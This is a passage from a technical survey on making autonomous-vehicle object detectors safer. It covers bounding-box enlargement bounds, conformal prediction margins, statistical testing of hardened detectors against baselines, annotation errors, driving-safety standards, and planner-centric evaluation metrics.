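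Much of the extra width may come from the prototype, which Cheng admits is not optimal. It enlarges the most probable box about its centre in rounds, multiplying the length by 1.05 and the width by 1.1 each time, until the box contains all the others. Five rounds add 28% to the length and 61% to the width, which matches the reported figures. In the example above, the loop needs five rounds to reach B's near end and produces a box 5.1 m long and 3.2 m wide. Calculating the smallest box around the group directly would give 4.5 by 2.1 m.

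The extra width matters most for a car in the next lane. If two cars, each 1.8 m wide, drive in the middle of adjacent 3.5 m lanes, the gap between them is 1.7 m. Widening the other car's box by 60% makes it 2.88 m wide and moves each side out by 0.54 m. The box still fits in its lane, but the gap shrinks to 1.16 m, or 0.66 m after subtracting a planner's buffer of 0.5 m.

City lanes are often narrower. In 3 m lanes the real gap is 1.2 m, and if the other car drifts 0.4 m towards the ego vehicle, the remaining 0.8 m is tight but passable. The enlarged box leaves only 0.26 m, less than the planner's buffer, so the ego vehicle has to brake or move over for a car that is still in its own lane. The 30% increase in length is less of a problem, since it adds about 0.7 m to each end of a 4.5 m car and makes a following vehicle stop slightly early.

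### A bound from a guaranteed overlap

In *Unaligned but Safe*, Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022) calculate how far a predicted box must be enlarged about its centre to guarantee that it covers the object. They consider the worst case, assuming that the IoU between the predicted and true boxes is never below some minimum m.

The union of the two boxes is at least as large as the object, so their overlap must include at least a share m of the object. In the worst case, the missing part is all at one end. For an object of length L, the predicted box then has length m·L and leaves (1 − m)·L uncovered. Growth about the centre adds the same amount at both ends, so the new length is m·L + 2(1 − m)·L, and the enlargement factor is

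k = (2 − m) / m

With m = 0.7, the predicted box for a 4 m car might be only 2.8 m long and flush with the car's far end. To cover the car, the box has to grow by 1.2 m at each end, to 5.2 m, which is 1.86 times its predicted length.

Most errors are milder than the worst case, but the enlargement factor applies to every box. If a predicted 4 by 2 m box has the right size but is 0.7 m too far away, the IoU is again 0.7, and extending the box by 0.7 m at each end would be enough to cover the object. The worst-case factor makes the box 7.4 m long and 3.7 m wide, which is wider than an ordinary lane.

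Schuster and colleagues compared the bound with errors measured on 2D car boxes, using the image detector YOLOv5s and a small set of simulated driving images. The table gives the factors by which box widths had to grow.

| Minimum IoU | Worst-case factor | Largest measured | Mean measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.26 | 1.08 |
| 0.7 | 1.86 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 0.8 | 1.50 | 1.44 | 1.04 |
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.02 |

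The typical box needs hardly any enlargement, but a few need a lot. At a minimum IoU of 0.7, even the mean plus six standard deviations (1.52) would not have covered the worst car. An engineer who assumes the errors follow a normal distribution would therefore choose too small a margin. The measured values are also probably lower than they would be on new images, because they come from the images used to train the detector.

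The earlier *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) defines a detection as safe if its box contains the annotated one, and takes the enlargement factor from such measurements. Schuster and colleagues point out that this works only if new data resemble the old, and that their own derivation doesn't need that assumption. Their geometry is certain, but the minimum IoU does need the assumption because it is a claim about the detector's future errors. KITTI's threshold of 0.7 decides which boxes count as correct, but a detector can still produce a box with an IoU of 0.5 on the road.

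The proof also requires both boxes to be aligned with the same axes, as they are in an image. Boxes in bird's-eye view can have different headings, so the result doesn't directly apply to them. Cheng's Lemma 1 buffer accounts for heading errors, but it depends on tolerances that the detector has to meet.

### A margin from measured errors

Conformal prediction uses the detector's errors on held-out data and makes no assumption about their distribution. An early application to driving, *Object Detection With Probabilistic Guarantees* (de Grancey and colleagues, 2022), added margins to 2D boxes around pedestrians.

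The method needs a score for each held-out object. For under-coverage, a suitable score is the shortfall, the distance by which the object's near side sticks out of its predicted box. A negative shortfall means that the box has room to spare. With n objects and an allowed failure rate of ε, the margin is the shortfall at rank

⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

counting from the smallest, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

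Suppose a team measures 19 cars held out from training and gets these shortfalls in centimetres: −20, −15, −12, −8, −5, −3, 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 13, 16, 20, 25, 31, 42 and 95. For 90% coverage, ε is 0.1 and the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the margin is the 18th value, 42 cm. For 95% coverage, it is the 19th value, 95 cm. For 99%, the formula gives rank 20, but there are only 19 values, so no finite margin is justified. That level requires at least 99 cars.

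The formula comes from ranking the new car's shortfall together with the other 19. If nothing distinguishes the new car from the rest, its shortfall is equally likely to take any of the 20 places, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the lowest 18, in which case 42 cm is enough.

This depends on exchangeability, meaning that every order of the old and new cars is equally likely. Successive frames of one car violate it because their errors are similar. A thousand frames of 20 cars therefore contain far less information than frames of a thousand different cars, and a team should count each car once. Calibrating in sunshine and driving in fog also violates exchangeability.

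*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) shows that a guarantee can fail when the weather changes. The study used camera images and calibrated a detector's confidence threshold, rather than a box margin, to miss no more than 20% of objects. With one threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand kept the share between 18.8% and 19.4%, but the vehicle must then identify the weather.

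Even with exchangeable data, the 90% is an average over possible calibration sets. The true coverage of a margin computed from one set varies around 90%, with a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points for a set of 19 cars and about 1 point for a set of 999.

A box has four sides in bird's-eye view. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti et al., 2026) treats the four coordinates of a 2D box separately and allows each a quarter of the failure rate, so that the coverage guarantee holds for the whole box. For 90% coverage of the box, each coordinate needs 97.5% coverage, which makes the margins larger. A team could instead score each object by its largest shortfall on any side. Every side would then get the same margin, so a large error in distance would also widen the box.

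### Coverage for the objects that matter

A guarantee of 90% coverage over all objects may not hold for the nearest ones. If 10% of cars are in the critical area, a margin that covers only half of them and 94.4% of the others still covers 90% overall. Calibrating the margin separately for the critical area fixes this.

A separate margin could also be smaller. Position errors usually grow with distance, so a margin calibrated on all cars may be needlessly large for those nearby, where free space is most valuable. But the team needs enough nearby examples to calibrate it. The 159 critical pedestrians that Lyssenko and colleagues found in nuScenes would be enough for 99% coverage but not for 99.5%, even if each was a different person.

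Margins can also vary from object to object. Ries and colleagues divide each error by the detector's estimate of its uncertainty before ranking the errors, then multiply the resulting margin by the uncertainty estimate for each new object. On three driving datasets, this improved the IoU of the enlarged boxes by up to 19% over fixed margins without losing coverage. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) uses a learned score based on features such as box size and confidence. The method halved the interval width from 102 to 51 pixels at the same 90% coverage and added about 3.5 ms per frame. An object's size in pixels depends on its distance, so neither result shows how many centimetres smaller the margins would be on the road.

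The definition of coverage matters even more than how the margin adapts. In *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023), a study of railway signals, boxes had to stretch by a factor of 9.83 under a strict coverage criterion, but only 1.56 when the aim was to cover most of each signal's area on average. The second criterion doesn't suit a vehicle, because a box that covers 90% of a 4 m car can leave out the nearest 40 cm.

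### Margins for 3D boxes

The most complete test of conformal 3D boxes took place indoors. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) enlarged the boxes that a pre-trained detector, 3DETR, drew around chairs, then passed the larger boxes to the planner of a four-legged robot. They wanted the robot to get through at least 85% of new rooms safely.

Each calibration room gets one score, which is the smallest margin that, when added to the predicted boxes, covers every chair from every sampled robot position. The worst viewpoint therefore determines the room's score. The resulting margin was 0.73 m on each side, whereas averaging over positions as well as rooms gave 0.02 m.

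In tests across 30 real room layouts, the robot was safe in 90% of trials with the 0.73 m margin. With the 0.02 m margin, it mistook occupied space for free space in every trial and hit a chair in half of them. Both margins were nominally calibrated to 85%, but only the larger one was calibrated for a complete drive.

A detector that runs ten times a second produces 50 boxes for a car that stays in view for five seconds. If each box has a 90% chance of covering the whole car, an average of five will leave part of it exposed. A team that wants to cover the car throughout the encounter should use the largest shortfall over the whole encounter as its score. Considering many viewpoints also helps because larger boxes change how the vehicle drives, so it sees objects from positions that may be rare in the calibration data.

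A margin of 0.73 m on each side would make a 1.8 m car 3.26 m wide, which nearly fills a lane. The robot still had room to move because Dixit and colleagues treated as occupied only the space covered by every enlarged box so far. If each box contains the chair, so does the region they share, and that region shrinks as the robot moves. This works because the chairs stay still. For a moving car, the software would first have to shift the old boxes to match the car's motion, which adds error.

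No published study yet seems to report both the coverage and the growth of conformal 3D boxes in road traffic. In *Query2Uncertainty*, the closest recent work on a driving dataset, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) trained camera and lidar detectors on nuScenes to predict a variance for each box's position and size. They corrected the variances according to how closely each object's features resembled those of correct detections in the training data. This gave better-calibrated uncertainties than standard corrections, on both ordinary data and data from shifted conditions. They did not evaluate enlarged boxes.

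An engineer could turn these variances into margins. Suppose the detector gives a standard deviation of 0.3 m for the centre's distance and 0.2 m for the length. The near end is half a length from the centre, so if the errors are independent, the standard deviation of its position is √(0.3² + 0.1²), or 0.32 m. With normally distributed errors, a margin of 0.52 m would cover the near end 95% of the time. Since a few boxes can have much larger errors than a normal distribution predicts, it would be safer to use the 0.32 m only for scaling and take the margin from ranked errors, as Ries and colleagues do.

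*SCORE* (Kim and Kim, 2026), a paper on drones, fits the margin to an obstacle's actual shape instead of using a box or another convex form. On data from underground spaces, this left more usable free space at the same coverage. The gain would be smaller around a car, which is already roughly a box, but the method could help with an articulated bus on a bend.

### Enlargement compared with retraining

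Enlargement is much easier to apply than the losses described earlier. A team needs only the detector's outputs and some annotated data, so it can harden a supplier's detector without access to the weights. Conformal margins also come with a stated coverage rate, which fine-tuning does not. In the EC-IoU paper, Liao and colleagues describe earlier worst-case and conformal methods as post-processing for 2D boxes, and argue that bird's-eye view is more directly linked to planning. Their argument favours calculating margins in metres on the ground rather than abandoning them.

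A margin cannot restore a missed object, because there is no box to enlarge. Many published guarantees leave out missed objects. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) notes that these methods typically pair predicted and true boxes by an IoU threshold before measuring errors. Objects without a matching box are therefore excluded from the calibration. Mukama (2024) lists the same limitation in *(Smaller) bounding box prediction regions*, for a method that produces smaller regions by modelling how the coordinates' errors depend on each other.

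To include misses, a team can give each one an infinite score, as *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) does for missing predictions in robot control. If the detector misses one of the 19 cars in the example, the miss ranks last and the 90% margin remains finite. If it misses two, the score at rank 18 is infinite, and no margin can provide 90% coverage. Taylor and colleagues similarly report that two of the three detectors in the railway study could not meet the target with any margin.

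*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) addresses misses by calibrating the confidence threshold and then the box margins, but this increases false alarms. When Taylor and colleagues calibrated the threshold for night-time images to miss no more than 20% of objects, the detector produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. If the detector produces no box for an object at any threshold, the object is still missed.

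Retraining can also improve a box without enlarging it. The EC-IoU loss mainly moves boxes towards the ego vehicle, whereas a fixed margin enlarges every box, including those that were already accurate. The two methods work well together because a detector with smaller errors needs a smaller margin. It therefore makes sense to retrain first where possible and then calibrate the margin.

Enlarged boxes also distort the usual scores. Adding 0.5 m to every side of a perfect 4 by 2 m box lowers its IoU from 1 to 0.53, too low to count as a match for a car in KITTI, while its USC stays at 1. The box still counts as a match in nuScenes because its centre hasn't moved. Engineers should score the original and enlarged boxes separately. They should probably give the tracker the original boxes, since a merged box can change shape from frame to frame and make a car that is moving steadily seem to speed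 up or swerve.

Changing margins can also cause planning problems. *KEPT* (2026) points out that earlier methods pass their conformal regions to an unchanged planner, which doesn't account for the distance needed to brake before a region that moves when the map is revised. If fog lowers the detector's certainty and the margin around a detected car suddenly grows from 0.3 to 0.8 m, the automated vehicle may be unable to stop before reaching the box's edge.

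### Counting each margin once

If the post-processing adds a full margin for errors that the planner's own buffer already covers, the vehicle pays for them twice. Schuster and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the planner's buffer from the required enlargement:

k_remaining = max(k − 2X / W_max, 1)

Here X is the buffer on each side and W_max is the object's largest possible width as seen by the camera. With k = 3, a buffer of 0.5 m and a large car seen from the side at an angle, 7.43 m across, the factor falls only to 2.87. Using the largest possible width keeps the result safe for every car but leaves most of the duplication for small ones. A box predicted to be 1.8 m wide needs to grow to 5.4 m under this bound, but ends up about 6.2 m wide once the planner adds its buffer.

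In bird's-eye view, the software knows each box's size in metres and can make the subtraction side by side:

extra margin = max(0, required margin − planner's buffer)

The Lemma 1 example required a margin of 0.32 m at the front and rear and 0.55 m on the left and right. If the planner already keeps a 0.5 m buffer, post-processing only has to add 0.05 m on the left and right. Adding the full margin on top of the buffer would take up 1.05 m on each side of the car, out of a real gap of 1.7 m between cars in neighbouring lanes.

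Only the part of the buffer meant for detection errors should be subtracted. If the planner needs 0.2 m of its 0.5 m buffer for inaccurate steering, 0.3 m remains for detection errors, and the extra margin on the left and right rises to 0.25 m. The detector and planner teams need to agree on this split in writing, because either team could later reduce its own margin, believing that the other's covers the error.

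Boxes can also be enlarged more than once before they reach the planner. A coverage loss may already have made them longer, and non-max-inclusion may have widened them. The conformal margin should therefore be added last and calibrated on boxes that have been through every earlier step. If those steps have made the boxes large enough, the shortfall at the required rank will be zero or negative, and no further margin is needed. Any later change to the network, the confidence threshold or the merging rule alters the errors, so the team has to calibrate again.

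## Testing whether hazardous errors have fallen

The test for a new loss, a critical head or a wider margin is whether the hardened detector makes fewer hazardous errors than the one it replaces, on data that neither has seen. Many published comparisons do not rule out other explanations for an improvement, such as longer training, more phantom detections or luck.

### Comparing a hardened detector with its baseline

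A fair comparison takes six steps:

1. Write down the hazard criterion before scoring anything. It can be as simple as Cheng's S2, but it must state the area and the matching rule. For Kaul and colleagues, switching the collision check changed the number of critical misses about sixtyfold, so a team that chooses its rule afterwards has a lot of freedom. If hardening does nothing and the team tries 20 unrelated criteria, there is a 40% chance that at least one shows a "significant" improvement.

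2. Give the baseline equal extra training, with its original loss, on the same data and for as many epochs. Otherwise the hardening gets credit for the additional epochs. A control with a plain overlap loss is also worth having, since that loss alone produced three-quarters of PGD's gain on KITTI.

3. Set the confidence thresholds so that both detectors report equally many phantoms in the critical area. Without this step, a gain may be no more than the effect of a lower threshold. The team should choose the thresholds on separate data and then leave them alone. Phantoms need a rate per hour or per kilometre because, as Ceccarelli and Montecchi point out, there are infinitely many boxes that a detector rightly doesn't report. Seconds of phantom per hour is safer than a count of phantoms, since a flickering one can get a new identity each time it returns.

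4. Report near and critical objects separately, by class. Suppose misses among 10,000 objects fall from 1,500 to 1,400, while misses among the 200 critical ones rise from 10 to 16. The total looks like progress. A gain for cars can hide a loss for pedestrians in the same way. Some groups will improve by chance, so the team should name the most important one in advance.

5. Train each version several times with different random seeds. Suppose three baseline runs miss 34, 40 and 47 critical objects, and three hardened runs miss 30, 38 and 43. A team that trained only one of each could see anything from 17 fewer misses to 9 more.

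6. Test on other places and in other weather. If frames from one drive end up in both the training and the test data, the detector has practically seen the test objects before. Whole drives should stay out of training, and preferably whole cities. With nuScenes, a team could train on Boston and test on Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left.

### A worked test: 40 misses against 30

Suppose a team tests a baseline detector and a hardened one on the same 1,000 critical objects, each a different road user. The baseline misses 40 objects and the hardened model misses 30, which is 25% fewer. All these numbers are invented.

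| | Hardened model finds it | Hardened model misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline finds it | 952 | 8 |
| Baseline misses it | 18 | 22 |

The two models agree on 974 objects, so only the other 26 can show which is better. McNemar's exact test treats those 26 as coin tosses. If hardening made no difference, each would be as likely to be a new miss as a recovery, and the chance of 8 or fewer new misses would be

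[C(26,0) + C(26,1) + … + C(26,8)] / 2²⁶ = 2,533,987 / 67,108,864 ≈ 0.038

where C(26,k) is the number of ways to choose k objects out of 26. Hardening could also have made the detector worse, so the test doubles this figure, which gives a p-value of about 0.08. The usual limit is 0.05, so the 25% fall is not yet established.

The hardening may still have worked. The 95% confidence interval for the share of recoveries among the 26 changed objects runs from 48% to 86%, which corresponds to anything from one extra miss to 19 fewer. This interval is more useful than the significance verdict, which a single object can change. With 7 new misses instead of 8, p would be 0.043 and the result would count as significant.

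Pairing greatly affects the p-value. If the team compared 40 in 1,000 with 30 in 1,000 as though the two rates came from different sets of objects, p would be about 0.22.

To have an 80% chance of confirming an effect of this size, the team would need about 51 changed objects, which means about 2,000 critical ones. Public datasets have far fewer critical objects for a single class. Lyssenko and colleagues had 159 critical pedestrians, and their safety-adapted loss cut FCOS's misses from 13 to 8. Even if the loss caused no new misses, so that all five changes were recoveries, the p-value would be 0.06. For RetinaNet, which went from 19 misses to 15, the lowest possible p-value is 0.13.

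A small p-value would be evidence only about the two trained networks in the test. It can't replace the repeated training runs, which show whether the method works in general or just produced one good network.

### Successive frames and zero misses

Errors on the same road user in successive frames are similar, which makes McNemar's test unreliable, just as it does a conformal margin. If 12 of the 18 recoveries in the example were of one cyclist in 12 successive frames, counting that cyclist once would leave 7 recoveries against 8 new misses, and the example would no longer show an improvement.

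If the team would rather keep all the frames, it can draw whole drives at random, with replacement, and recalculate the difference in misses a few thousand times. The spread of the results then reflects the similarity between frames and between road users on the same drive.

A detector that misses nothing in a test can still have a miss rate above zero. If it misses each object with probability p, the chance of no misses among n independent objects is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on the miss rate of p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. Zero misses among 1,000 critical objects is compatible with a miss rate of up to 0.3%, and zero among 159 with up to 1.9%. To support a claim of fewer than one miss in 100,000 encounters, a team would need about 300,000 independent encounters without a miss.

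### How the matching rule creates and hides errors

The number of misses also depends on the rule that pairs boxes with objects. Under the 2 m rule, a box that is 2.1 m off produces both a miss and a phantom. If fine-tuning then moves it 0.2 m closer, both errors disappear, although the detector hasn't found any new objects.

The matching rule can count a long vehicle as missed even when the detector places the dangerous side correctly. If the detector places the near end of a 12 m bus exactly right but estimates its length as 7 m, the centre is 2.5 m off and the bus counts as missed. The rule is too lenient for pedestrians. If the detector misses a child but reports a phantom 1.8 m away, the rule pairs the two and counts neither error.

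*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) evaluates a lidar obstacle check with a rule closer to what a planner needs. A detection must cover at least 75% of the obstacle and may overestimate its distance by no more than 10 cm plus 5% of the true distance. That allows an overestimate of 0.6 m for an obstacle 10 m away and 2.1 m for one 40 m away.

A team can learn more by sorting the hazardous errors into three groups than by looking for one perfect rule. In the first group, the detector puts no box within, say, 4 m of the object. In the second, there is a box nearby, but it is too far off to match. In the third, the matched box leaves the object's near side exposed by more than the planner's buffer. Criticality weights should mainly reduce the first group, and the coverage and EC-IoU losses should mainly reduce the other two. If a new placement loss seems to reduce the first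 group, the team should look for another cause.

### Errors in the labels

Some apparent misses are annotation errors. Bansal and colleagues ran their obstacle check on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo dataset, with 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk. The automatic evaluation reported 163 misses, but when they inspected the lidar points by hand, they found that none was real. In 153 cases, the annotated box was visibly too large or out of place. The other ten were one vehicle in successive frames, which the algorithm had found but split into two boxes.

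Label errors thus produced apparent misses for 2% of the obstacles, which is not far below the miss rates of 3% and 4% in the worked example. If 20 of the 22 objects that both models missed there had bad labels, hardening would have halved the real misses, from 20 to 10. The p-value would stay the same because it depends only on the 26 objects that just one of the models missed.

Checking by hand can bias the comparison. If people review only the hardened detector's misses, its miss count can only fall. They should review both detectors' misses without knowing which detector made them. They should also check a sample of the successful detections, because a label that is too small or too far away can make an exposed object look covered. Bansal and colleagues inspected only the apparent misses, so they could not have found such errors.

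### One missed frame or many

Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) argue in *STEAM & MoSAFE* that a single missed frame is usually harmless, because the vehicle can compensate by braking harder afterwards. If the detector keeps missing an obstacle as the vehicle approaches, however, the vehicle eventually cannot brake hard enough to avoid a collision. They therefore define hazardous errors as patterns over time, for example by the total time an obstacle is missing from the output. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) give the example of a drive in which the detector misses something within 20 m in at least 30% of the recorded moments.

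Total time doesn't always distinguish scattered misses from sustained ones, so a team should also report the longest gap in detection. Suppose two detectors each miss a car in 10 of 100 frames, at ten frames a second. One misses every tenth frame, and tracking software can easily bridge those gaps. The other misses ten frames in a row, and at 50 km/h the ego vehicle covers 14 m in that second. Both detectors have 90% recall and include the car in their output 90% of the time, but the longest gap is one frame for the first and ten for the second.

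Hardening could remove hundreds of single-frame misses without removing any long gaps in detection. In one nuScenes scene, Kaul and colleagues found that BEVFusion missed the car ahead in the same lane for 38 annotated frames, or about 19 s. Counting missed frames gives this failure the same weight as 38 single-frame misses on 38 different cars.

The dataset's annotation rate limits how precisely a team can measure gaps in detection. Annotated frames in nuScenes are half a second apart, so a 0.4 s dropout can fall entirely between two of them. Ganiuly and colleagues saw collisions on the motorway when dropouts lasted longer than 0.4 s. Argoverse 2 suits this purpose better because it has annotations every tenth of a second.

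### What a safety argument can take from the results

A detector can miss a pedestrian even when every component works as designed. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers this kind of hazard. It addresses risk from "functional insufficiencies", which include poor performance and poor specification, at driving automation levels 1 to 5. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers broken hardware and ordinary software faults.

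Under ISO 21448, as Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe it, engineers first identify the hazards and set acceptance criteria. They then look for the insufficiencies behind each hazard and the conditions that trigger them, such as bad weather or an unusual-looking object. They test known hazardous scenarios, use further testing to search for unknown ones, and evaluate the remaining risk before release. The standard has separate clauses for known and unknown scenarios, and verification of sensing is in the clause on known ones.

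This comparison can support a statement such as "in these conditions and under this criterion, the detector missed 3% of critical objects, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0% to 4.3%". It helps much less in finding unknown scenarios, because a fixed test set contains only what somebody recorded. A relative improvement is also not enough if the detector still misses 3% of critical objects when the acceptance criterion allows 1%, however bad the baseline was.

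ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI components specifically. It gives principles for building an assurance argument for each project rather than detailed product requirements, because applications differ too much and the technology changes too fast. It includes clauses on datasets, quantitative targets and approving a network again after retraining. It does not cover hazard analysis, so a team has to take its hazard criterion from the vehicle-level work. ISO lists both documents as due for revision.

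UL 4600, a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, centres on a safety case. *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (UL Standards & Engagement [ULSE], 2023) describes this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. The standard doesn't prescribe a technology, and its requirements are necessary but possibly not sufficient, according to the official scope in *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (ULSE, 2022). *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) combines the standard with ISO's specification for automated driving systems. Judging by the official summaries, none of these documents gives a miss rate at which a detector counts as safe.

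It is hard to convert a detector's miss rate into a crash rate. Salay and colleagues found that existing safety cases make claims about crashes per million miles and about detector accuracy but don't connect the two. They propose breaking the crash rate down by dangerous situation. For each situation, a team multiplies how often it arises, how often the detector then produces the dangerous pattern of misses, and how often that pattern leads to a crash. If a vehicle approaches a stopped car twice an hour, the detector fails in one approach in 100,000, and half of those failures end in a crash, this situation causes one crash per 100,000 hours. By the rule of three, confirming the detector's failure rate would take 300,000 approaches without a failure.

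Even a perfect test result can leave a gap in the argument. In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, Cheng, Schuster and Burton examine a simple measure, which is to make every predicted pedestrian box 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as high. They start with two claims:

- On the training data, the enlarged boxes always cover the labels.
- The training data represent the operating domain so well that whatever holds for the data also holds on the road.

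The second claim is far stronger than any real team could justify. Yet even with both claims, a theorem prover could not derive that the enlarged boxes cover pedestrians on the road. The proof succeeded after the addition of the claim that each label covers the actual pedestrian and the obvious rule that a box covering a label also covers whatever is inside the label.

The missing claim also matters for methods that combine the confidence in each piece of evidence into an overall figure. With full confidence in the first two claims, these methods would return 100%, although the conclusion does not follow. Cheng, Schuster and Burton therefore treat such figures as upper bounds at best. By their standard, a team has shown that a safety measure is effective only if its evidence logically implies the safety goal. For a hardened detector, that means defending the labels, the test data and the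 hazard criterion as well as the fall in misses. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) adds that researchers who propose a safety method should show that it reduces the overall rate of safety-related failures. Researchers have shown this for hardly any of the hardening methods.

### An independent check for the misses that remain

Training will not remove every miss, so a vehicle can carry a second obstacle detector that works differently. Bansal and colleagues looked at four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. Three involved undetected trucks or a roadside crash barrier, and one involved a pedestrian whom the software ignored after changing how it classified the person. Their design, Perception Simplex, supplements an ordinary driving system, Baidu's Apollo 5.0, with a safety layer that uses no neural network.

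The safety layer uses Depth Clustering, an algorithm that measures the slope between neighbouring lidar points. The slope is close to zero on a flat road and steep on the back of a car, and in the Waymo test the algorithm treated anything steeper than 10° as an obstacle. It doesn't classify obstacles, because a vehicle can avoid occupied space without knowing what occupies it. The safety layer then checks whether the network's boxes cover each obstacle. If they don't, and the vehicle could hit the obstacle before stopping, the safety layer brakes.

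Since the algorithm is plain geometry, Bansal and colleagues could calculate the smallest obstacle that it is certain to separate from the ground at each distance. For the Waymo lidar, this was less than 0.5 m tall anywhere within 75 m. From the distance D available for stopping, they derive a maximum safe speed:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Here a is the braking deceleration and L is the delay before braking. In their simulation, a is 7.5 m/s² and L is 0.01 s, which gives 17.7 m/s, or 64 km/h. This delay is optimistic, because the safety layer's calculations alone took up to 0.048 s. With the 0.3 s that Kaul and colleagues assume between sensor and brakes, the limit drops to 56 km/h.

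The design was tested in 2,400 simulated runs in which the ego vehicle approached another vehicle in its path. In some runs, the other vehicle was deleted from the network's output. Up to the speed limit, outcomes were as good as when the ego vehicle braked fully from the start. Above that limit, it collided more often than with immediate full braking.

The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, and the safety layer can respond only by braking. The Waymo evaluation counted missed obstacles but not phantom ones, so it is unclear how often the safety layer would brake unnecessarily, which could endanger anyone close behind. In one simulated drive past a vehicle in the next lane, the layer caused some extra braking but hardly changed the speed.

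Bansal and colleagues found no real misses among 7,565 obstacles, but this is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they counted the same obstacles frame after frame in only 16 scenes. If the scene is the independent unit, the result is compatible with a miss in up to 17% of clear-weather scenes, whereas treating all 7,565 obstacles as independent would put the miss rate below 0.04%. They also excluded 5,194 obstacles that were closer than the point where the lowest laser beam reaches the ground, a limitation they consider easy to fix.

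A backup check helps most when it fails on different objects from the main detector. If the detector misses 3% of critical objects, the check misses 1%, and their failures are unrelated, the combined miss rate is 0.03%. But neither the check nor any lidar detector can find an object that returns no lidar points. If such objects make up a third of the detector's misses, the combined miss rate is at least 1%. A team should therefore measure the check on the objects that the hardened detector missed. With only 30 of those, as in the worked example, a check that finds them all could still have a true miss rate of almost 10% on objects the detector misses.

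## Finding out whether hardening prevents collisions

Removing hazardous errors from a detector's output doesn't necessarily prevent collisions, because the output passes through a tracker, a motion predictor and a planner before the vehicle acts. Each of these can reduce the effect of a detection error or make it worse.

### From the box to the brakes

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, point out that a missed frame may do no harm if the tracker is still tracking the object. A tracker can bridge the gap by projecting the object's previous motion forward, which works for a car at a steady speed. But if the car starts braking at 4 m/s² just as the detector loses it, after one second the tracker places it 2 m too far ahead and overestimates its speed by 4 m/s.

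They also warn that the vehicle can collide even when no box is farther away than the real object. Suppose the vehicle drives at 10 m/s towards a stationary car, and the detector reports a box every 0.1 s. From one frame to the next, the true distance falls from 30 m to 29 m, but the boxes are at 28 m and then 28.5 m. Both boxes are nearer than the car, so they would pass USC's distance check. Yet the gap seems to have grown by 0.5 m while the vehicle moved 1 m forward, so the stationary car appears to be driving away at 15 m/s. A real tracker averages over more frames, so its error would be smaller, but that error could still delay braking. Neither USC nor EC-IoU measures how steady the boxes are from frame to frame.

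The planner tolerates a detection error if its buffer is large enough or if the path doesn't go near the object. But a small error can have a large effect when the planner has to choose between two very different actions. For example, if a gap in oncoming traffic is barely long enough for a left turn, a box 0.3 m too far away can change the decision from waiting to turning.

### What open-loop and closed-loop tests can show

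An open-loop test runs the software on a recorded drive and scores its output. The recorded vehicle follows the human driver's path, regardless of what the planner proposes. In a closed-loop test, the planner's decisions move the vehicle, usually in a simulator, and the next sensor readings depend on where it ends up.

If a planner brakes half a second late at 50 km/h in a closed-loop test, the vehicle is then about 7 m closer to the obstacle than it should be, and the planner has to recover from there. In an open-loop test, the next plan starts from the human driver's position, so the delay doesn't carry over.

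Open-loop tests use real sensor data and can show that a better bounding box leads to a different plan, but not whether the vehicle would have hit anything. Closed-loop tests can show this if the simulated sensor data and road users are realistic enough. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes simulating both realistically as an unsolved problem.

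### PKL: how far an error changes the plan

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed an open-loop measure called planning KL-divergence (PKL). They trained a neural planner on about 1.2 million vehicle trajectories from nuScenes. Given a map and the boxes from the past two seconds, it assigns a probability to each 0.3 m square where the ego vehicle might be at various moments over the next four seconds. PKL compares its output for the true boxes with its output for the detector's boxes:

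PKL = Σ_Δ D_KL( p(x_{t+Δ} | true boxes) ‖ p(x_{t+Δ} | detected boxes) )

Here x is the ego vehicle's position, Δ runs over the future moments, and D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q) measures how far the distribution Q differs from P. A perfect detector scores 0.

PKL measures how much a detection error changes the plan, but not whether the new plan is dangerous or merely hesitant. Suppose the planner can only stop or drive on. When a car is ahead, the planner gives stopping a probability of 0.9 using the true boxes. If the detector misses the car, that probability drops to 0.1, and the divergence is 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9), or 1.76. If the road is clear and a phantom raises the probability of stopping from 0.1 to 0.9, the divergence is also 1.76.

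PKL captures differences that standard scores miss. When Philion and colleagues deleted nearby or fast-moving cars from the true boxes, PKL rose more than when they deleted the same number of distant or slow ones, while NDS hardly changed. They also showed people pairs of faulty detections that PKL and NDS ranked in opposite order. In 79% of 730 responses, people judged the one with the higher PKL to be more dangerous. This is evidence that PKL matches human intuition, although some comments suggested that participants had not fully understood the task.

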